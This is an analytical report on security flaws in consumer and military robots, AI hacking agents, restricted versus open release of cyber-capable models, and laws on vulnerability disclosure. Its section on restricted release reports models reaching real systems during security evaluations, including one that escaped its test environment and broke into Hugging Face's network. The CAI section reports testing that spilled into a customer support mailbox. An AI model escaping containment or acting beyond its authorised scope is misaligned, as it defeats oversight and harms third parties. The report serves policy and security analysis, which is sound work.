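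Rescana, a company that sells risk-management services, published a warning about UniBLEed titled *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*. The text says there is no evidence that criminals or state-backed groups have used the exploit, and that the only known exploitation was in demonstrations by researchers. A count of attacks based on such headlines would wrongly include this one.

An attack could still have gone unnoticed, because a robot that secretly sends out video may behave normally and few owners are likely to inspect its network traffic.

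In the best-documented use of UniPwn, Laflamme and his colleague gained full access to the Go2 they had bought, and then found the two flaws that Unitree repaired in February. UniPwn therefore helped make the Go2 safer in a way that a warning alone could not have. Sharing it privately with known researchers would have provided some of this benefit, but the UniPwn researchers would then have had to decide whom to trust.

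Ordinary owners also have a reason to want such tools. According to Hackaday, people used an earlier flaw in the Go1 to unlock expensive features for free. Laflamme drew on the work of RoboVerse, a community that takes Unitree's software apart and develops its own. The Hacker News reports that after Unitree's cloud repair in 2026, owners could still recover the key to their own G1. Treating owners differently from strangers is sensible because an owner who alters a robot at home takes most of the risk personally and a stranger who does it takes almost none, although bystanders are still at risk.

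Police were among the users with most reason to worry. Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the force before publication but got no response. It is unclear whether the force changed anything afterwards. AHA! mentions reported uses of Unitree robots in hostage situations and bomb disposal, where a nearby attacker would have a motive and an opportunity.

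The threat research company Recorded Future (2026) has since advised organisations to treat a robot like any other networked device with cameras and radios. It recommends stricter purchasing, tighter network controls and a plan for working without the robots if the whole fleet has to go offline. Such a plan would have helped a police force in September 2025, when the safest response was probably to stop using the robot near the public until a repair arrived.

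### How often robot makers repair flaws

Unitree's slow response in 2025 was not unusual. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, launched a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in its first analysis the group found confirmed evidence of a repair for 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8%), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

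Manufacturers may have repaired some of the other 128 robot flaws without announcing it, and a repair that nobody has checked may or may not count as confirmed. UniBLEed is hard to classify because new firmware exists but the flaw's discoverer has not tested it. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up a repair in the public code, whereas robot firmware is usually secret. Part of the gap between 49.8% and 90% may therefore reflect how visible repairs are rather than how often companies make them.

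By the group's own assessment, 81 of the 255 robot flaws could have serious physical effects. If repairs are as common among these 81 as among the rest, about 40 have no confirmed repair. The real number could be much lower if manufacturers fix the most dangerous flaws first, or higher if those flaws are the hardest to fix.

Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in or waiting for the owner to do something. In the larger set of 1,134 records, 79% allowed an attack over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. But the larger set includes AI software, which is normally attacked over a network, so the first figure is a better measure of how exposed robots are.

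The database is also not a random sample. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Another manufacturer may have few known flaws only because outside researchers can't afford to test its robots. VicOne, which helped build the database, sells robot security and benefits if customers consider robots unsafe. However, VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as vendor-neutral.

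Even so, a low repair rate is consistent with what researchers have found elsewhere. IOActive (2026), a security firm, recalls that four of the six robot makers it warned in 2017 replied. Two promised repairs but never made them, and one flaw took more than a year to patch. The firm also reports, in its account of three newer robots, that the manufacturer Hypershell said it was not accepting reports from outside researchers.

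Makers of household robots have sometimes done better. Some combinations of flaws in Ecovacs vacuum cleaners and robot lawnmowers allowed a takeover from Bluetooth range, as UniPwn did. GCVE lists the repaired firmware version for several models, so owners can check their own machines. A flaw in SharkNinja's Shark vacuums let one vacuum send commands to others. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the company repaired it through its cloud service in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything. The researcher who found the flaw had seen about 674,000 vacuums in one region that seemed to have the affected feature.

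### Unrepaired flaws in the Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. In October 2025, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), described three flaws in the robot. One, which INCIBE rated critical at 9.2 out of 10, let an attacker impersonate the operator's control tablet and take full control of the robot.

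Nine months later, in July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three more flaws, in a newer version of the control app. An attacker on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw could let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control, in which case an emergency stop on the operator's tablet would be of little help.

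Both advisories say nobody had reported a solution, and neither records any exploitation. Ghost Robotics may have sent repairs to its customers privately, as a supplier to armed forces might prefer. If so, a security team that reads only the public advisory cannot tell whether its robot is safe.

INCIBE explained what each flaw allowed but published no working exploit. This was more cautious than UniPwn's approach and gave owners enough information to keep untrusted people off the robot's network, but it has not led to a publicly confirmed repair. Unitree announced repairs within days of UniPwn's full release, although its first updates failed. The comparison suggests that publishing a working exploit is a better way to get a company's attention, but the two companies have very different customers, and Ghost Robotics has less reason to respond publicly.

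## AI hacking agents: open release and vetted access

An AI hacking agent is a program that uses a language model to look for security flaws and try to exploit them. The model picks an ordinary security tool, runs it, and uses the result to choose what to try next. Unlike an exploit such as UniPwn, an agent is not limited to a few products.

Developers have released AI hacking capabilities both openly and through vetted access. The robot-security firm Alias Robotics leads development of Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source agent that anyone can download. Anthropic and OpenAI have limited either a whole model or some of its abilities to vetted users.

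### CAI and three consumer robots

In March 2026 a team led by Alias Robotics published *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a study of three robots that it had tested with CAI. The study lists nine flaws in a Hookii lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton (whose motors help the wearer walk) and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. The researchers rated 16 of the 38 flaws critical and 14 high.

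Most of the serious flaws came from a lack of basic protections. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range, so a stranger might be able to switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was hanging on the glass. The lawnmower's flaws also exposed other mowers, because Hookii had given all its mowers the same login details. The researchers found 267 connected mowers and confirmed they could send commands to any of them.

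The total of 38 is a little high. Two of the window cleaner's entries are data-protection failings. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws by reading code and never confirmed them with an exploit. They saw another flaw once and could not reproduce it, and they inferred one more from a chip's usual settings. Excluding these six entries leaves 32 flaws in three products.

### How much CAI did alone

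The study describes CAI's discoveries as autonomous because CAI started with only the name of each product and found the robot's connections and weaknesses from there. But a human operator guided each test and intervened for safety when testing reached the manufacturer's servers. The team also included Olivier Laflamme, who had found the later Unitree flaws, and a researcher from IOActive. A beginner using CAI might find much less than these specialists did.

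CAI took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 for human experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their times for CAI are approximate and not controlled measurements. In the one real comparison they mention, an outside human-led team tested the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The estimate for experts averages 11 hours per robot, so it may be too high. If people needed five hours for each robot, CAI would have been about twice as fast, rather than almost five times as fast.

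The study gives no cost for these tests. It cites other research in which AI programs rebuilt exploits for flaws already in the CVE catalogue for an average of $2.77 each, but finding a new flaw in a robot is a different task.

Alias Robotics also has an interest in the result. It develops CAI, the agent it was assessing, and offers a protection system for robots that the study proposes to extend with AI. The flaws are believable, since a missing password is easy to check, but people who do not develop CAI need to test the claims about speed and autonomy.

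### What happened to the reports

The researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers. Hypershell refused to take reports from outsiders, and the study mentions no fixes by any of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they are withholding details of how to exploit the flaws until patches exist, but Hypershell's refusal means a patch for the exoskeleton may never come. The paper also describes some of the flaws so precisely that a skilled reader would have little left to work out.

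The team decided not to request entries in the CVE catalogue, arguing that it mainly gives researchers credit and does little to get flaws fixed. Their frustration is understandable, since only about half of the known robot flaws have a confirmed fix. But leaving flaws out of the catalogue does not make manufacturers fix them any faster, and it makes the flaws harder for a shop or an owner to discover.

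The tests also spread beyond the robots the team was examining. Login details left in Hypershell's software gave the researchers access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails, and they retrieved the 20 most recent. The customers who wrote those emails had not agreed to take part. Someone who downloads CAI to test their own lawnmower could end up in other people's accounts in the same way, and might not realise it in time to stop.

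An open agent could be very useful to a small manufacturer, though. The manufacturer could run CAI on a new product before selling it, without applying for access, and would probably find missing passwords like these. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend such tests, but there is no public evidence that these three manufacturers have started doing them.

### Criminal use of open agents

Criminals took an interest in open hacking agents soon after the first ones appeared. In September 2025 the security firm Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing HexStrike AI, an open-source framework meant for defenders. Some claimed to have used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment, but their own claims are weak evidence that the attacks succeeded.

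The evidence from 2026 is stronger. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attackers had used AI frameworks designed for red teaming in incidents at organisations in several sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC named Artex as the framework receiving the most attention, and Artex was reportedly also used in an attack on the European Commission. No comparable report seems to exist for CAI.

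The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the frameworks gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and larger in scale. Each attack may involve little that is new, but the total harm still grows because one person can attack many more organisations.

It is less clear whether the total number of attacks has risen. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). These reports fit the NCSC's later warning if attackers were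 using AI partly for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised them all up to $100 million in total credits for using the model.

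Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the decision to be careful. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. This second test is closer to an attack on a robot because industrial control systems operate physical equipment.

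The restricted release led to many repairs. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after an early version of Mythos Preview found them. But Mosk found that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not change. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so finding flaws was already much faster than repairing them.

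Despite the vetting, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers, Bloomberg reported in April 2026. Anthropic said it was investigating. Unlike criminals with pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, these users did not have their own copy of the model, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

Keeping a model private also doesn't prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which a model escaped its test environment in July and broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face.

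### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI chose to sell its strongest models widely and restrict what most customers can do with them. Its programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Individuals can join by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered some participants a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests.

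Everyone else gets a model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face broader refusals and closer monitoring. A determined attacker can still try more than once, and the NCSC reports that some attackers buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

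OpenAI's approach reaches many more defenders than Anthropic's restricted release did. It also depends more heavily on safeguards, because anyone can buy the product that has the dangerous ability.

### Who was left out

None of the named Glasswing partners is mainly a robot maker, although Amazon builds warehouse robots and NVIDIA supplies software and chips for robots. It was reasonable to choose organisations whose software many people depend on, because fixing a flaw in Linux or Apple's software protects far more people than fixing one in a robot lawnmower.

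Robot makers can still benefit indirectly. Many robots run on Linux, for example, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. But a Linux repair helps a robot's owner only if the manufacturer passes it on. The Hookii mower in the CAI study contained outdated standard components with known flaws, so its owner could not count on receiving such repairs.

Vetted access also excludes a large group of robot manufacturers because of their nationality. The three robots in the CAI study came from China and Taiwan, and Unitree, AgiBot and UBTECH are Chinese. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies majority-owned from China, even when they operate elsewhere. A Chinese manufacturer that wants to test its robots with AI would probably combine an open-source agent with an open-weight model. Open release therefore helps some of the most important defenders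 of robots, whom vetted access cannot reach.

Independent researchers such as Makris and Laflamme are another difficult case, because Project Glasswing was designed for organisations. Anthropic offered individual security professionals a separate verification programme for a less capable model, and OpenAI accepts individuals directly. But an identity check can't establish whether a researcher will wait for a repair before publishing.

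### The December 2026 test

The strongest evidence about what general models can do comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network on which AISI tested three OpenAI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, unlike The Last Ones, this network has strong security controls and no route that the designers deliberately left open. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

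| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models proposed explanations, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before. Its chief executive said it had expected the network to resist for much longer.

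Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, $168 is far less than a company would pay a professional tester for the same work.

The test involved office computers, and a robot presents different problems, such as unusual hardware and radio connections. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is somewhat more relevant to robots because it includes real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. A well-protected robot might therefore still withstand an attack by such a model, but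 the three robots in the CAI study were not well protected.

### The case that withholding buys little

Critics of restricted release argue that other developers soon offer the same ability. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users, a view Uren largely shares.

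Events after April 2026 support this view. Within weeks of Mythos Preview being announced, AISI found similar hacking ability in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to ordinary customers with safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that AISI considers hacking ability increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, it is hard to improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to hack.

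The security company AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws, went further and argued that much of the ability was already public. It gave small open-weight models the code in which Mythos Preview had found some of its most publicised flaws, and all eight models it tried recognised one of them. This was easier than Mythos Preview's task, because finding the right code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

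An open-weight model also has no supplier monitoring how people use it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### The case that withholding buys months

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

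In July 2026, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch AI's figure does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI also cautioned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match recent jumps in capability, such as that of Mythos Preview.

If Epoch AI's gap applied to both models, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived in October or November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive around May or June 2027. Defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. The Decoder reports that AISI also treats the gap as time to prepare and warns that it is shrinking.

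Six months is long enough for a large software company to make most repairs, but it leaves much less spare time for robot makers such as Unitree, which needed nearly four months to repair the two Go2 flaws. A manufacturer that never gets access to the stronger model cannot use it during the delay to find flaws in its own robots.

Attackers can also learn from a security fix before owners install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox normally updates itself, but a robot whose owner has to start the update could stay exposed for much longer.

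AI may eventually speed up repairs as well. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defensive agents that would write, test and install repairs on a robot in real time, but the study does not include a working one. Automatic repair is also riskier on a machine that moves, since a faulty change to an exoskeleton's motor software could injure the wearer. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues more generally that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

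Some supporters of open models have become less certain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered how dangerous such models were after a series of critical flaws came to light in October 2026. Lambert also thought security teams' heavy workload could be a sign that the system was working, as more people and money went into patching.

The delay was probably worthwhile for Mythos Preview, because the organisations with access used it to repair widely used software. It did much less for robots. To change that, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to give access to robot makers or the researchers who test their products, and the manufacturers would have to accept vulnerability reports.

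### Whether robot-specific tools still matter

A general model can probably find many robot flaws without a tool made for robots. The faults in the CAI study were mostly missing passwords and shared login details, which are common in other connected devices. The human team found similar faults in the exoskeleton within hours. Withdrawing CAI would therefore do little to protect those three products.

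The software around a model makes some difference. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, argues that testing models alone understates the danger, because the risk comes from the combination of model, tools and freedom to act. For robots, that software might help a model use Bluetooth or understand the messages between a robot's parts. The CAI study does not measure this contribution. Testing the same model on the same robots with and without CAI would help measure it.

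AISI's test also provides little evidence about faults in a robot's learned model. An agent that can break into a company network could probably rebuild RoboPAIR from the published description. Results that took many trials on a particular robot, such as RedVLA's collection of dangerous scenes, might be harder to recreate because the agent would need a copy of the robot policy or the robot itself.

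The case for withholding is clearest for a finished exploit that targets a robot vulnerability no one has fixed. General models have made such exploits easier to produce, but a novice is still much more likely to succeed with a working one, and running it leaves no record with an AI company that might notice the attack.

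## Laws on reporting flaws and publishing attack tools

Disclosure deadlines such as Project Zero's are voluntary, but laws also affect what a researcher can publish and what a robot maker must do when it receives a report. Suppose a researcher in Germany buys a Chinese robot dog and finds a flaw in its Bluetooth software that lets a stranger take control. The researcher writes a tool that exploits the flaw so that owners can test their own robots, but it would also work on someone else's robot. The researcher plans to tell the maker first and publish the tool later. Chinese, European and American rules could all affect this plan.

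### China's two-day rule

China's rules on product vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. Intrinsec's *China* (2024) explains that they extend the country's 2017 Cybersecurity Law and apply to hardware and software companies. According to the law firm Han Kun, a maker must keep a channel open for outside reports and, when it learns of a flaw, verify it, assess the possible damage and arrange a repair. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says that the maker has two days to pass each report to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

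If the German researcher emails the maker on Monday, the Chinese government should therefore know about the flaw by Wednesday, probably long before there is a fix. Asking the maker to keep the flaw confidential would not change this. Critics fear that the state uses such reports for its own hacking. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the increase probably reflected the first year of the rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it does not show that any particular attack began with a report to the ministry.

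People who look for flaws inside China face tighter limits. According to The Record, they may not publish details of a flaw before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to repair it, unless the ministry agrees, and they may not publish exploit tools that put networks at risk. They also may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. These rules do not bind the German researcher, but a Chinese co-author could not legally share an unpublished flaw with the researcher or help release the tool before a repair.

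The ministry has enforced the reporting rules against a large company. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the software's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government. Chinese researchers probably learned from this that following normal international practice could get their employer penalized.

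The rules have had less visible effect on how robot makers treat outsiders who report flaws. Unitree had no mailbox for security reports until May 2025, although makers should have had an open channel for them since 2021.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Cars are an exception because they have their own cybersecurity rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the timetable, with an early warning due within 24 hours of the maker learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

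Reports go to national response teams through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market, including robots people bought years ago.

The duty to report starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. The German researcher's tests and the publication of the tool do not trigger it. If a stranger then used the tool to take over somebody's robot, the maker would have 24 hours to report it after finding out. Nobody has documented a criminal attack with UniPwn or UniBLEed, so the act would probably not have required Unitree to report either one to European authorities. The Chinese rules required a report within two days.

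The narrow trigger was partly a response to criticism. In October 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would tempt spies and thieves. The act still creates such a collection, but it contains flaws that at least one attacker already knows. National authorities can also delay passing on a sensitive report. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the conditions for doing so to a Commission regulation of December 2025.

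The rules that matter most to an outside researcher apply from 11 December 2027. A maker must then have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. It must also repair flaws without delay, provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and publish information about the flaws it has repaired. The UniPwn researchers had almost none of this in 2025. But the act sets no fixed number of days for a repair, so the German researcher would still have to choose a deadline.

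Until then, little can force a reluctant maker to cooperate. ComplexDiscovery notes that the article on penalties did not take effect early, so on the face of the text, fines cannot apply before December 2027. The reporting platform also opened without a way for outsiders to report flaws voluntarily. If the maker does not answer, the researcher can contact the national team that coordinates disclosure, which in Germany is part of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

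The act is less clear about faults in a robot's learned model. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A jailbreak that makes a robot run into people could fit this definition, but a maker may argue that a robot policy that grasps a knife by mistake is unreliable rather than vulnerable. The reporting form will also be hard to fill in for a fault that has no corrective measure.

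The act does not cover open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business, so an academic could post a free test tool without taking on a maker's duties. A security firm that sells the same tool would have to handle and report flaws in the tool itself.

Organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use, such as some software foundations, have lighter duties as "stewards". According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), they must report exploited flaws to the extent they are involved in a product's development. This could matter for robots because many robot makers use the same open-source components.

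### Tampering under the Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to machines that makers put on the market from 20 January 2027. Their control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. Makers must protect the software and data that a machine needs to operate safely from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in that software.

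Under these rules, the maker of a new robot dog could not dismiss the Bluetooth flaw as a data problem if the flaw let a stranger drive the robot into someone. Authorities can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall an unsafe machine. NHTSA declined to order a recall of the Kias and Hyundais partly because thieves had caused the harm. A robot maker would find it harder to use that argument under the Machinery Regulation, especially once a published tool has made the attack easy to foresee.

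After an accident, the required records could also help investigators tell an attack from an ordinary fault, but only if they cover the relevant software and investigators can read them. The records probably won't reveal an attack that used misleading words or a changed scene without altering any software.

### Hacking tools in German and British law

The researcher's greatest legal risk may come from German criminal law. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes bypassing security measures to access data not intended for the offender. Section 202c sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for preparing such an offence by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. *Synopse* (2024), a side-by-side comparison of the current law and a proposed reform, shows that the same rule applies to preparing to alter data unlawfully. The rule could therefore cover a tool that changes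 a robot's software.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that section 202c covers only programs written or adapted for an illegal purpose, not every program that criminals could use. The researcher's tool would probably be lawful under this reading, particularly if its documentation is clearly addressed to owners. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer scientists' association, still objects that the law criminalises people who find flaws, regardless of their motives. It also notes that the law contradicts the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires companies to report flaws, while German law obstructs outsiders who want to do so.

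Finding a flaw can be legally riskier than publishing the tool. In the Modern Solution case, a programmer discovered that a company's software contained a readable password to a database with the details of hundreds of thousands of online shoppers. The programmer used the password to look at the database, and a court fined them €3,000 in 2024. Testing a robot in one's own laboratory is legally safer than following its connection to the maker's server, where other customers' data may be stored. UniBLEed relied partly on a flaw in such a server.

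In November 2024, the justice ministry, then known as the BMJ, proposed a reform to separate legitimate security research clearly from crime and raise the penalties for serious attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure (BMJ, 2024). According to heise online's *CCC*, access would be lawful if its purpose was to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, such as the maker or the BSI.

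The proposal would have helped the researcher look for the flaw but not publish the tool because, as Kipker points out in *The new cybercriminal law*, it left section 202c unchanged. The proposal never passed, and the old law still applied as of August 2026. heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the head of the BSI has since called for researchers to be free from prosecution, but that the ministry was still examining the matter and could give no timetable.

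According to *Computer misuse offences*, Britain's equivalent, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, makes it a crime to supply a program intending it to be used in a computer offence, or believing that it is "likely" to be. The second of these offences could apply to a well-meaning researcher, since anyone who publishes a working exploit may expect somebody to misuse it. The maximum sentence is two years.

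The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, says prosecutors should consider what the program does, whether its author gave it to a closed and vetted list of professionals or posted it openly, and whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes. Possession alone is not an offence, and suspicion that someone might misuse the program is not enough.

These tests suit an established product better than a new research tool, because no tool has many legitimate users on the day of its release. Prosecutors also ask whether the program is sold commercially through legitimate channels. The Computer Crime Research Center reports that when the first version of this guidance appeared, the Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton objected that much software is free. Metasploit's core, CAI and most of the robot harnesses are also free. If the researcher in the example worked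 in Britain, sharing the tool with vetted testers would be safer than posting it, but owners could not then use it.

The British government has promised a legal defence for researchers. In May 2026, sources told The Record that the planned version would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also need to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold.

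This defence would not protect someone who published a robot exploit, or even someone who tested a robot over Bluetooth. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), introduced in June, does not mention computer misuse in its long title. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reports that members of the House of Lords were still asking for reform after the bill was introduced.

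### Copyright and AI testing in the United States

American law could apply if the researcher worked in the United States or presented the tool there. Copyright law forbids breaking a digital lock, such as the encryption on a robot's firmware, even on a machine one owns. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. One, renewed in October 2024, allows good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device if the work takes place in a setting designed to avoid harm and its results are used mainly to improve security or safety.

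The exemption covers bypassing a digital lock but not distributing a tool that does so. A separate exception in the law permits tools made solely for security testing with the owner's permission, but it is hard to apply to a program that anyone can download. The researcher's tool would carry less legal risk if it tested the Bluetooth flaw without defeating any encryption that protects the robot's software.

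In the same 2024 review, the Librarian rejected an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office had found that researchers' main obstacles were terms of service and the threat of losing their accounts, not the ban on breaking digital locks. A person who sends jailbreak prompts to a robot's language model may not be breaking a digital lock. The decision was reasonable as copyright law, but it left testers dependent on companies' promises not to punish them, which is the problem Longpre and Appel's reporting plan is meant to solve. Supporters can request the exemption again in the next review, whose exemptions are due in October 2027.

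Federal prosecutors have said since 2022 that they will not charge good-faith security research under the main hacking law. CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* notes that this policy does not prevent state charges or lawsuits by companies.

Automated testing also raises the question of who is responsible. *cfaa*, a collection of posts on the hacking law by Masnick, Cushing and Gellis, covers an August 2026 ruling by a federal appeals court. The court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" that the law forbids, though it can be hard to tell which person. Someone who points an agent like CAI at a robot and finds that it has opened a company's mailbox therefore probably can't shift responsibility to the software.

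### The export exemption for disclosure

Sending details of a flaw from Germany to China can also count as an export. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, not including China, agree on which exports of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In 2013 they added software for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", along with related technical knowledge. Researchers protested that an ordinary bug report might need an export licence.

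The members responded in 2017 by exempting technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The EU's export rules have the same exemption, so the German researcher can explain the flaw to the Chinese maker without a licence.

The exemption covers only knowledge, but the rules also exclude finished software that anyone may obtain and pass on. A freely published tool therefore needs no licence, while a controlled tool that its developer gives only to selected foreign testers may need one. This is odd because vetted access is usually more cautious than open publication. The licence requirement probably affects few robot tools, since a harness that rearranges objects or rewords instructions does not create or deliver intrusion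 software. A commercial platform for breaking into robots would come closer to doing so.

### Whom these laws deter

The case for restricting tools is that police can act against a supplier before anyone is hurt. The Crown Prosecution Service says Britain created its offence because of the market in "hacker tools". A ban could also keep the easiest tools away from casual attackers, even if experts still wrote their own. The Kia and Hyundai thefts show how many people may try a physical attack once it requires no skill. A Chinese-style ban on publishing exploits before a flaw is fixed would have kept UniPwn from Unitree owners' neighbours, as well as from researchers.

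But in July 2025 Unitree indicated that its repair might take years. A ban lasting until the repair was finished would have let the company decide when its critics could publish, and kept Laflamme from using UniPwn to find the two Go2 flaws that Unitree later fixed.

The main objection is that such laws deter testers more than criminals. Testers work under their own names and have employers, while many attackers are anonymous or live in countries that will not extradite them. In 2020, 80% of British security professionals surveyed by the CyberUp Campaign worried that they could be prosecuted for doing their jobs, Computer Weekly reports. The campaign wants the law changed, and those who worried did not necessarily give up any projects. Still, The Record reports that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws.

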